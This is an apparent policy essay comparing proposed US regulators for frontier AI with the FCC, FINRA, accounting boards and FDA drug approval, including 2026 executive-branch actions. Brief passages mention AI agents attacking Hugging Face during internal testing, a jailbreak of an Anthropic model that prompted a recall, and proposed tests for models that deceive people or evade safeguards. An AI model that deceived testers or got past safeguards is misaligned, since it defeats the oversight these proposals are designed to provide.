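Tom Wheeler's 2024 essay for Brookings drew on his four years in charge of more than three million spectrum licences. He had found licensing an imprecise way to regulate. The government originally expected broadcasters to provide diverse voices, competition and fairness in return for their licences, but the industry gradually got those expectations weakened or removed. The Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to air opposing views on controversial issues, ended in 1987. The licences still kept competitors out and made their holders rich, and the holders used their wealth to gain political influence. Wheeler expected an AI licence to be a similar "golden ticket" for companies like OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

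This part of his argument conflates two kinds of licence. A television licence is valuable because the spectrum has room for only a few stations. But the FCC's three million licences also include roughly 750,000 for amateur radio operators, who each passed an exam. The FCC doesn't limit their number, so these licences have no scarcity value. Altman's proposed licence would be closer to the amateur kind, since any developer that met the standards could get one. Marcus's worry about rules that only large companies can afford would still apply, but it concerns the standards more than the licence.

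Wheeler also doubted that anyone could enforce an AI licence. While he was at the FCC, it shut down a pirate station run from a Brooklyn attic with an ordinary laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter. He predicted "pirate AI" too, because free models were already good enough for many purposes and anyone could modify them. He quoted a leaked Google document's claim that experimenting with AI now took only one person, an evening and a "beefy laptop". A licence for the largest developers would do nothing about fake videos, fraud and other harms that people could produce with smaller models.

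Wheeler's preferred model was the FCC's treatment of Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy that giggled when a child touched it. Elmo gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet the FCC's limits, but the agency did not tell the manufacturer how to build the toy. Wheeler pointed out that food safety rules work in a similar way, as do building codes that require a house to withstand an earthquake. He wanted standards for the effects of AI that would apply to every provider, large or small. Industry, government and civil society would draft them together, and a new federal agency would approve and enforce them. He called Altman's proposal two-thirds right, for its standards and agency but not its licence.

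The FCC's limit on the Elmo toy's signal is a good model for regulating the few AI risks that a regulator can measure. A limit on effects doesn't go out of date when developers change their methods, and it doesn't favour one company's design. But the FCC can measure Elmo's signal with an antenna, and the signal is the same whoever owns the toy, whereas the effect of an AI model depends on what its user asks for and does with the answer. Wheeler moved quickly from technical standards for a toy to "behavioral" standards for fraud, privacy and truth, which a laboratory can't measure the way it measures a radio signal.

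### Pirate AI in 2026

Wheeler divided the industry into "Big AI", which kept its models private, and "Small AI", which relied on weaker models that were free to download. That division no longer held five months after his essay, when Meta released Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download. Its largest version took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so a licensing law with the threshold of 10^25 that both Anthropic and ControlAI later proposed would have covered it.

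The harder problem in 2026 is that the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. These models trail the leading American ones by some months. An American agency could refuse to license a Chinese model, but its developer could still publish it from China, and Americans could download it.

People who run a downloaded model on private computers would be harder to find than a pirate radio station. A pirate station has to broadcast to reach an audience, and inspectors can trace its signal. Running a model privately sends out no such signal. But laptops are less of a problem than Wheeler thought, at least for the strongest models. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes, several times the memory of even an expensive laptop.

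Cloud companies rent out servers large enough to run a model for a few tens of dollars an hour, so a regulator could warn them as the FCC warns landlords. It could also warn the websites that host models for download. Ordering both to remove a particular model would stop casual users, but not someone who already had a copy and either owned a server or rented one abroad.

Even so, a licence for the leading developers would achieve more than Wheeler's comparison implies, because it would delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Suppose a company trains a model in January that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and an open-weight model matches it in September. If the licence makes the company restrict access, banks and hospitals have eight months to find and repair their own flaws before everyone has the same tool. How useful the delay is depends on what people can do with it. It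 would be less useful against a biological weapon, because a country cannot patch its population's immune systems as it can patch software.

Wheeler's own solution, a standard for behaviour, has the same gap as licensing, because someone who ignores a licence will also ignore a standard. He answered that fraud is already illegal. The police can prosecute a fraudster afterwards, but prosecution would come too late to prevent a harm that kills thousands of people.

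### The existing FCC

President Trump has tried to give the FCC a part in AI policy, though mainly to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order of December 2025 told the agency to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the FCC had to begin doing so within 90 days of the Commerce Department publishing a review of those laws. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said the agency would open a proceeding and was "open-minded" about the result, FedScoop reported. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reviewed the year's main federal attempts to override state laws. It lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC),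 but no FCC rule.

Harold Feld, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Knowledge, argues that the FCC has no power to override state AI laws. An agency can override state law only on subjects Congress has let it regulate. FCC chairman Brendan Carr had pointed to a section of the Communications Act about state laws that block telecommunications services, but an AI model is not a telecommunications service. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* also cites a case in which the FCC had tried to make television manufacturers include copy protection. A federal appeals court ruled that the agency's authority did not extend to what a set does after it has received the signal. By that reasoning, the FCC's authority to test a laptop's radio emissions does not extend to an AI model running on the laptop.

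Feld concedes that the current Supreme Court might disagree. But if he is right, even the narrowest version of an FCC for AI would need a new law.

### Proposals for a new commission

Two days after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*. Bennet had introduced an earlier version in 2022, and his announcement, *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022), named the FDA and the FCC among its precedents. The 2023 bill added generative AI and adopted the FCC's old standard almost word for word, requiring the new commission to regulate platforms according to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity".

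The commission proposed in Senator Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 would have five members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. It could write rules, investigate companies and fine them up to 15 per cent of a year's global revenue. Its budget would grow from $100 million to $500 million over about four years, according to the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024) from Bennet's office. For the largest platforms, the commission could require audits of algorithms and public risk assessments. It would not license anyone or approve products before release.

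An 18-member Code Council would propose technical standards and codes of conduct. Six members would come from the platforms, six from public interest groups and universities, and six from technical fields such as data science. The council would spend six months to a year on each proposal, and the commission would then have 45 to 90 days to accept or reject it. Adopting a standard would therefore take roughly seven to fifteen months, about as long as an AI model stays current. The commission could also write rules without the council.

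The bill would have been a poor fit for frontier models. It defined a platform as an online service that connects users with one another or with goods and services, including content that algorithms generate. ChatGPT would probably qualify, but a model that a company used only internally, or that someone downloaded and ran on their own server, would not. The strictest rules applied to "systemically important" platforms, which had to have significant engagement among their users. Facebook fits that description much better than a chatbot does, because chatbot users mostly talk to the chatbot rather than to each other.

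The bill never passed. Later in 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to create another commission and require the dominant platforms to obtain licences from it, but that bill did not pass either.

Public Knowledge took up the idea again in an April 2025 report by Feld and Lisa Macpherson, which recommended an independent commission similar to the FCC, with powers over competition and consumer protection and a large research role. Wheeler was among the experts at a 2024 workshop that informed the report. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025), some participants preferred an executive agency, which might act faster, or a research body that set standards without enforcing them.

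The report acknowledged that two developments had weakened the case for a commission. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, so a broad mandate might give a new commission less power than it gave the FCC. President Trump had also dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which put the independence of all such commissions in doubt.

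Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal* argues against simply enlarging the FCC. An agency that has long regulated networks might favour them over the services that run on them, and the FCC lacks expertise in digital platforms. Public Knowledge would treat AI as both a tool and a platform. Its main concerns are racial bias, disinformation, privacy and the high cost of entering the market.

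Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. "You actually need another agency," he told a conference in Washington (Broadband Breakfast, *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists*, 2026). He thought the government was ignorant about AI, partly by choice. For example, he said nobody in government was asking what universal service, the policy of bringing telephone and internet connections to everyone, should mean now that people also need AI. He said an agency with the right staff and procedures would at least ask. That is a reasonable argument for having experts in government, but it doesn't settle what they should require of an AI developer.

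### MacCarthy's objection

Mark MacCarthy (2023), who supports a digital commission, made one of the better arguments against giving it authority over general-purpose AI. *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* proposes an agency for social media, search engines, online marketplaces, app stores and advertising technology, which would deal with AI wherever those industries used it. The agency would step in if sellers on a marketplace let an algorithm fix their prices, or if false images spread on a social network, just as New York City requires employers to audit their AI hiring tools for bias.

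Overseeing AI models requires people who understand machine learning deeply but need not know much about any one business, whereas a digital regulator needs people who understand advertising markets and content moderation. If one commission did both jobs, it would probably spend most of its time on daily disputes between platforms and their users.

MacCarthy left open whether the country should have a separate AI agency, so his objection does not count against Altman's or Levin's proposal. It does count against the Bennet-Welch bill as a way to control frontier models. A plan to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help is unrelated to the problems Bennet and Welch listed, such as the collapse of local journalism or the treatment of small businesses.

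### Has the FCC outlived its purpose?

Jamison, an economist at the University of Florida, wants to abolish the FCC, the agency that these proposals copy. Congress created it to oversee telephone monopolies and a few broadcasters. The monopolies are gone, and broadcasters now compete with Netflix and YouTube. Jamison argues that as the commission's original work disappeared, it became a tool for whichever party held the White House.

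He cites examples from both Democratic and Republican administrations. In 2014 Wheeler was working on a compromise over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. President Obama then publicly demanded the strictest rules, and Wheeler adopted them. During Wheeler's chairmanship, 26 per cent of the commission's votes split along party lines, compared with 8 per cent under other Democratic chairs and 4 per cent under Republicans. In July 2025 the FCC approved a merger involving CBS's owner after the companies committed to a diversity of viewpoints in news. Later that year President Trump suggested that ABC and NBC might lose their licences for political bias, and within a month Carr was publicly criticising the networks' coverage.

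Jamison admits that the evidence does not prove Carr was following orders. A party-line vote may also reflect honest disagreement. But Senator Blumenthal, who supports regulation and proposed an AI licensing body with Hawley in 2023, has a similar complaint. In Law360's *Sen. Blumenthal Demands FCC Response To Inquiries*, he says that the FCC's investigations of broadcasters have chilled free speech.

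The most important lesson from the FCC for anyone designing an AI agency is that licensing can give a regulator influence over speech. The law forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts, but a station that needs its licence has reason to worry about what the chairman thinks of its news. AI models answer political questions for a huge number of people, and a commission that could revoke a developer's licence in the "public interest" would have similar influence over those answers, whichever party controlled it. A law that let the agency act only on named dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would leave much less room for such pressure.

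Jamison would keep some of the FCC's functions, moving spectrum auctions to a technical agency and device approval to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets measurement standards. Wheeler disagrees with him about almost everything else, but both think the government should keep testing what devices emit. Of the FCC's three roles, device testing is the most worth copying for AI, though only for the few effects that somebody can measure. A commission is easier to set up because it needs neither a scarce resource nor a reliable test, but creating one leaves most of what developers must do undecided.

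### Computing capacity as the new spectrum

Spectrum licensing is the least suitable template for AI regulation. Radio signals can interfere with each other, but one company's AI model does not stop another's from working, and copying a model leaves the original intact. Computing capacity is the closest equivalent to spectrum in AI, because advanced chips are expensive and a chip training one model cannot train another at the same time.

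Wheeler moved towards this view in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), written for the thirtieth anniversary of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. That law made local telephone companies open their networks to rivals. Wheeler describes chips, cloud computing, models and applications as layers, each of which a few companies could use to shut out competitors. He wants rules like the 1996 law's for AI, so that a start-up can get computing power and access to models on fair terms. He argues that these rules must come before safety audits, since nobody can audit a system without access to it.

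The telephone precedent is not encouraging. The FCC took more than 100 actions to carry out the 1996 law, but by Wheeler's own account large companies won anyway, and much of the old AT&T recombined. Jamison thinks the prices regulators set for using the established networks discouraged new companies from entering. A duty to sell computing power to every customer could also conflict with safety rules that require data centres to turn some away. Wheeler makes an exception for security and safety, but a regulator would have to decide how broad it should be.

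He is proposing access rules, which differ from licences to use a scarce resource. Useful radio frequencies are limited, and without some system of rights their users would interfere with one another. Factories can make more chips, and the market already allocates them by price. A data centre licence of the kind Microsoft and ControlAI proposed would use computing power as a convenient point for inspecting what developers are doing, without requiring the government to decide how much each developer gets.

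The government would have to make that decision only if Congress deliberately made computing power scarce. Suppose Congress limited all American frontier training to 10^28 operations a year and auctioned 100 permits for 10^26 operations each. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^27 operations would need 20 permits. This would closely resemble a spectrum auction, and Wheeler's complaint about enriching incumbents would apply in full, because the largest companies could outbid everyone else.

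A limit on computing power would also weaken each year as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given model halved every year, then after three years the same permits would allow models that once needed eight times as much. Radio engineers also keep finding ways to fit more calls into the same frequencies, but the FCC welcomes this because it wants people to communicate more. An agency trying to slow AI down would, at that rate of improvement, have to halve the number of permits each year to keep the limit equally strict.

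## An industry-funded body modelled on FINRA

The FDA, FAA, NRC and FCC are federal agencies, but the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers' firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Lawyers call such a body a self-regulatory organisation. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one for frontier AI.

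### How FINRA polices brokers

A US brokerage that sells shares to the public must register with the SEC and, in nearly every case, join FINRA. Its brokers must pass FINRA's exams, and it pays fees that rise with its revenue and staff. Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy writes in *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms.

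FINRA's examiners read a firm's records and check, for example, whether its brokers have been selling risky investments to pensioners. Some firms have gone four years between examinations, and FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* describes a move to six years. FINRA can fine a broker who cheats customers or expel the firm, which usually puts it out of business. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

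FINRA writes its own detailed rules, but the SEC can reject or change them. The SEC can take up to 240 days after publication to review a disputed rule.

The SEC gained this much control gradually. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) traces the system to a 1934 law that left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. Congress extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. But self-regulation fell short often enough that in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the private bodies' rules and penalties. Membership became compulsory for most brokers only in 1983. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's firm but missed his fraud for years.

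### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis called for a standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as a frontier model. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he preferred this kind of definition to a compute threshold.

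A developer would share a frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure how much the model could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would also check whether it writes out its reasoning in words that people can read. The body would update its tests about once a quarter. Developers would help write them at first, but Hassabis wants the body to eventually create its own secret tests so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

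Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The final version would therefore be product approval like the FDA's. Axios, comparing the two plans, noted that Amodei instead wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the start.

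Hassabis doesn't explain who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. The developers would know the most about the tests' flaws, but would also gain the most from calling the tests unready. A law could deal with this by setting a date for the tests to become compulsory.

He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Competitors who agreed privately to slow down might break antitrust law, so a federally supervised body could be useful here even if its tests were poor.

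### Pay, hiring and knowledge

Hassabis favors industry funding because it would help attract excellent technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests need. The main federal pay scale tops out at just under $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI companies pay experienced researchers, and federal hiring takes about three months on average. A private body could match market salaries, hire within weeks, and raise money from its members without waiting for Congress to pass a budget. It could also use its members' engineers to help design tests, much as the FAA delegates work to Boeing's engineers.

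But Congress could fix the money problem without creating a private body. The SEC has its own, higher pay scale. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's review work. A private body mainly adds freedom from federal hiring rules and procedures.

Federal supervision could take away some of that freedom. If a supervisor needed 240 days to approve a disputed change to the tests, a body that updated them every quarter would have written two more versions before it could use the first. To avoid this delay, Congress would have to let the body change its tests without approval and reserve federal review for larger decisions, such as what counts as a failure.

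### The Treasury plan

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to the story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new regulator would report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the idea.

Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that Bessent had taken a larger part in AI policy after banks warned that advanced models could threaten the systems they use to send each other money. Anthropic and OpenAI, meanwhile, thought the government had overreacted. In June, American export controls had led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had significantly changed one of its own at the government's request. A standing body with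 published tests would at least be more predictable. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's version.

The Treasury plan was vague about what tests the regulator would run and who would pay for them. It was also unclear why the SEC should supervise the regulator, since the SEC protects investors and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public. By mid-September, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) described the planned regulator as reporting to a Treasury official instead of the SEC.

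The plan appears to have stalled. On 3 September Hoefer still described it as reportedly under consideration. On 14 September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the leaders of several large technology companies, including Google, the parent of Hassabis's company, signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor, and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord allowed that these steps might later become law. In July Hassabis had said he wanted his standards body running "before year-end" (Axios, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*), which now looks very unlikely.

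The accord is much weaker than FINRA. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. The question is fair, though she has an interest in the answer because her company sells such audits. FINRA's members at least answer to a single examiner they did not choose.

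### Five unresolved questions

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen and Elham Tabassi judge that a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable, but that its design matters more than its legal form. They raise five questions that the proposals left unanswered. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

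They first discuss independence, comparing companies that fund their own evaluators with banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that bundled mortgages into a security paid an agency such as Moody's to rate it. If the agency was too strict, the bank could take its business to a competitor. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that had received its top rating in 2006.

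The comparison is only partly fair to FINRA, because a brokerage cannot choose a more lenient alternative to it. The comparison fits the White House accord better if each company can pick its own auditor. But an AI body would depend more on each member's money than FINRA does. If 3,200 firms shared FINRA's costs equally, losing one would reduce its income by about 0.03 per cent. If five AI developers shared the AI body's costs equally, losing one would reduce its income by 20 per cent, and any of them could threaten to leave as long as membership was voluntary. FINRA gives public representatives a majority on its board, though Nguyen and colleagues note a concern that those representatives can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

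FINRA has never had to deal with national security. It handles confidential broker records, whereas a body that tested every leading AI model before release would hold secrets from all the developers at once, including information on how to attack a power grid. Foreign spies would have good reason to target it. If intelligence agencies took control to protect those secrets, the public might learn little about what the tests found. Nguyen and colleagues want three levels of disclosure agreed in advance: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities.

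The body would also need people outside the industry to accept its judgements. European and Asian governments may not trust an American organisation that American companies fund. Many citizens worry about jobs and privacy, which Hassabis's tests would not cover. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. That would probably help with trust. But the body would find it harder to finish in 30 days if it had to judge AI's effect on jobs as well as whether AI could help people make biological weapons.

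A voluntary scheme looks weakest on access. Evaluators today mostly see what a company chooses to show them, under a confidentiality agreement that covers one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues would make companies commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally. This would improve on Hassabis's plan, whose 30-day review would have missed the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluation to become a career in its own right, with rules to stop evaluators from treating the job as a step towards working for a developer.

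Their last question is whether anyone can measure the risks well enough. A model can change after a test, and results often come without an estimate of their uncertainty. They therefore recommend certifying a company's processes, monitoring continuously, and admitting that early results deserve only provisional confidence. Higher salaries would help recruit people to work on this problem but wouldn't solve it by themselves.

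### Separating the rules from the money

Nguyen and colleagues' main remedy is to split the work between organisations with different funding sources. For a test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, a group with no industry funding would decide how much help is too much. AI companies would pay for the software and equipment that all testers share, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public service, such as RAND, would then run the test.

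With this division, a developer could pay for the laboratory without influencing the pass mark. This is a better protection than giving public representatives a majority on the board, because it doesn't depend on who holds the seats. But Nguyen and colleagues don't say where the neutral money would come from or who would pay the evaluators. If Congress provides the money, the body would again depend on the annual budget that industry funding was supposed to avoid. Writing standards should at least cost much less than testing.

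They also say little about who could stop a release. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws on the history of financial regulation in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026). He argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow part but cannot replace public oversight.

### Could a private body block a model?

Once tests became compulsory, a private body could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market. American courts are wary of private bodies with that much power. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its officials enforce federal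 law without being appointed as the Constitution requires.

The Alpine case suggests that a federal agency would have to review any decision to block a model. Frazier thinks this defeats much of the purpose of self-regulation, which was supposed to avoid the delays that closer supervision brings. That may be too pessimistic, because expulsion closes a working brokerage, whereas a developer waiting a week for a review can still sell its older models.

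Frazier would create several small private bodies instead. One, overseen by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, might test for cybersecurity risks, and another, overseen by the health department, for biological risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, would set minimum standards for all of them. Only the government could block a release. Placing the bodies under existing agencies would use expertise those agencies already have, but none of them specialises in AI systems that escape their developers' control. Frazier also wants the bodies to compete, and admits that developers might look for the most lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies.

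### An accounting board for AI

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wants AI standards to be set outside the government. He argues that the president has controlled almost every federal agency since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, and would control an AI regulator too. He would instead borrow the model used in accounting, where private boards write the standards and outside auditors check whether companies have followed them.

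The accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 a board with full-time members replaced it. The members gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The United States has a similar board.

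Gadinis thinks AI companies already have many of the necessary procedures. For example, Microsoft has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and one review led it to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But the industry lacks a common written standard and independent auditors to verify that each company meets it.

Such a standard might require a developer to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, have someone outside the project review the results, and record who approved the release. An auditor could check that the developer took these steps without being able to judge whether the model was safe. That makes the scheme practical now, while the science of testing is immature. But a developer could carry out the tests faithfully, pass an honest audit, and still release a dangerous model because the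 tests were not good enough.

Neither the board nor the auditors could stop a release. Accounting standards work because the law enforces them. A company with publicly traded shares must file audited accounts with the SEC, and can be removed from the stock exchange if it doesn't. Even with that enforcement, Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts, so Congress created a new board in 2002 to inspect auditors.

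An AI developer that failed its audit could keep selling its model unless its customers or insurers objected, or a law required it to pass before release. Customers might well object to poor security, but they have less reason to reject a useful model because a stranger could misuse it. A federal official would have to enforce such a law, and under the ruling that worries Gadinis, the president could probably dismiss that official.

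## What the White House order and the bills in Congress took from the agencies

On 6 May 2026, one of President Trump's senior advisers described an FDA-style system for AI that the White House was considering. The president signed an order on 2 June that ruled it out. Three bills now in Congress borrow much more from the FDA, the FAA and the NRC than the order did.

### Hassett's remark and the cancelled ceremony

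Alarm about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview started the discussion. The model, announced in April, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a possible order on such models. He said they would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

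Hassett was describing premarket approval, and others around the president did not want it. Görgen (2026) writes in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, reportedly played the remark down. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, answered Hassett, also on Fox Business. He said the real danger was that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems and leave American developers alone.

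The draft order that followed was very different from Hassett's description. It would have let developers choose whether to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days, and it ruled out any mandatory licence. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of the heads of the leading AI companies. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already on planes.

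Sacks had called the president that morning. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), he reportedly told Trump the industry worried that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump before he postponed the signing. Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead. But days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked him to make testing mandatory.

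Sacks had a point that reviewing an American model cannot keep its abilities from attackers for long if a Chinese laboratory will publish an equally capable one in six months. But strengthening computer systems, which he said the government should do, takes time, and the draft order would have given defenders some of that time through early access. His other worry, that a voluntary scheme would not stay voluntary, was harder to dismiss, because an executive order cannot stop a later president or Congress from making it mandatory.

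### What the June order set up

Most of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns the government's own computers. It tells agencies to improve their defences, hire security specialists and help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get better tools. The Treasury is to run a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

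One section covers the review of new models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, uses classified benchmarks to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who also get the model early so that they can repair their own systems.

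The 30-day window ends when the developer releases the model to those partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer gives the government access on 1 March, the partners on 31 March and everyone else on 31 May, the government has the model for three months before the public does. However, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still meet the terms.

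A shorter window also means fewer models under review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute noted that developers recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every developer used the full window, reviewers would have about six models to test at once with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window.

The scheme is much closer to what the companies were already doing than to anything at the FDA. Anthropic had released Mythos to a limited group under Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. The order adds the government to the early users and gives it a say in choosing the others.

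The definition also covers only one danger, hacking, so it would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at helping someone design a pathogen.

### The order beside drug approval

The FDA can keep a drug off the market, but under the June order a developer can decline the review, or ignore what the reviewers find, and still release its model on schedule. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the May draft and the signed order contain the same clause against mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

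The order also doesn't require the developer to prove anything. A drug company must produce evidence that its product is safe and works, whereas under the order the government does the testing, and it measures how capable the model is. Crossing the NSA's threshold only makes a model eligible for early access, and doesn't count as failing a test the way an unsafe drug fails one. Carpenter and Ezell argued for a veto on the grounds that companies take more care over evidence when a sale depends on it, but no sale depends on evidence under this order.

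Drug reviews are also far more public than the NSA's tests of AI models. Since 2007 the FDA has had to publish the analysis behind its approvals, but the NSA's benchmarks are classified and officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Some secrecy is sensible, because a published hacking test could teach attackers something and developers could train their models to score well or badly on it. But the order doesn't require the NSA even to name the models it has tested or say whether each crossed the threshold, which it could do without revealing any questions.

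Görgen thinks the choice of reviewer is the biggest departure from the FDA model, since the FDA is a civilian agency that takes public comments on its rules. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access. Both can be right, because the NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government but also breaks into foreign computers. It therefore has its own uses for an unknown flaw that a model discovers, while an FDA reviewer has no use for a dangerous drug. Putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse reduces this conflict of interest a little.

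A drug company that the FDA turns down can go to court, but the June order, by its terms, creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. This matters less to developers, whom the government cannot refuse anything under the order, than to a company that officials leave off the list of trusted partners. That company's competitors might get a model weeks before attackers do and have time to repair their software. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, acknowledged that choosing the partners gave officials a way to favor some companies over others.

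The order's system most closely resembles voluntary notification. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* doubted that it would change much in practice, because five leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, examine their models before release. The order also gives Wiles a part in deciding which models count as covered, which CSIS took as a sign that political judgement would come before technical judgement. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein similarly criticized the White House for treating voluntary review as the maximum when it should have been the minimum.

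### Control by letter

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The government's most forceful step relied on a different law. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive requiring it to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

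Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that, by Anthropic's account, the government acted because it believed it had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to get past the model's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that other models on sale posed the same risk, and that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people used. Those who lost access included allied governments that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their critical systems.

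This was effectively a recall, and the closest agency practice is the FAA's emergency directive. But an FAA directive specifies the work needed before the aircraft can fly again, and the FAA bases it on published standards. Commerce had no published standard for how well a model should resist jailbreaks, so outsiders could not judge whether Fable 5 fell short or whether Anthropic was right to object.

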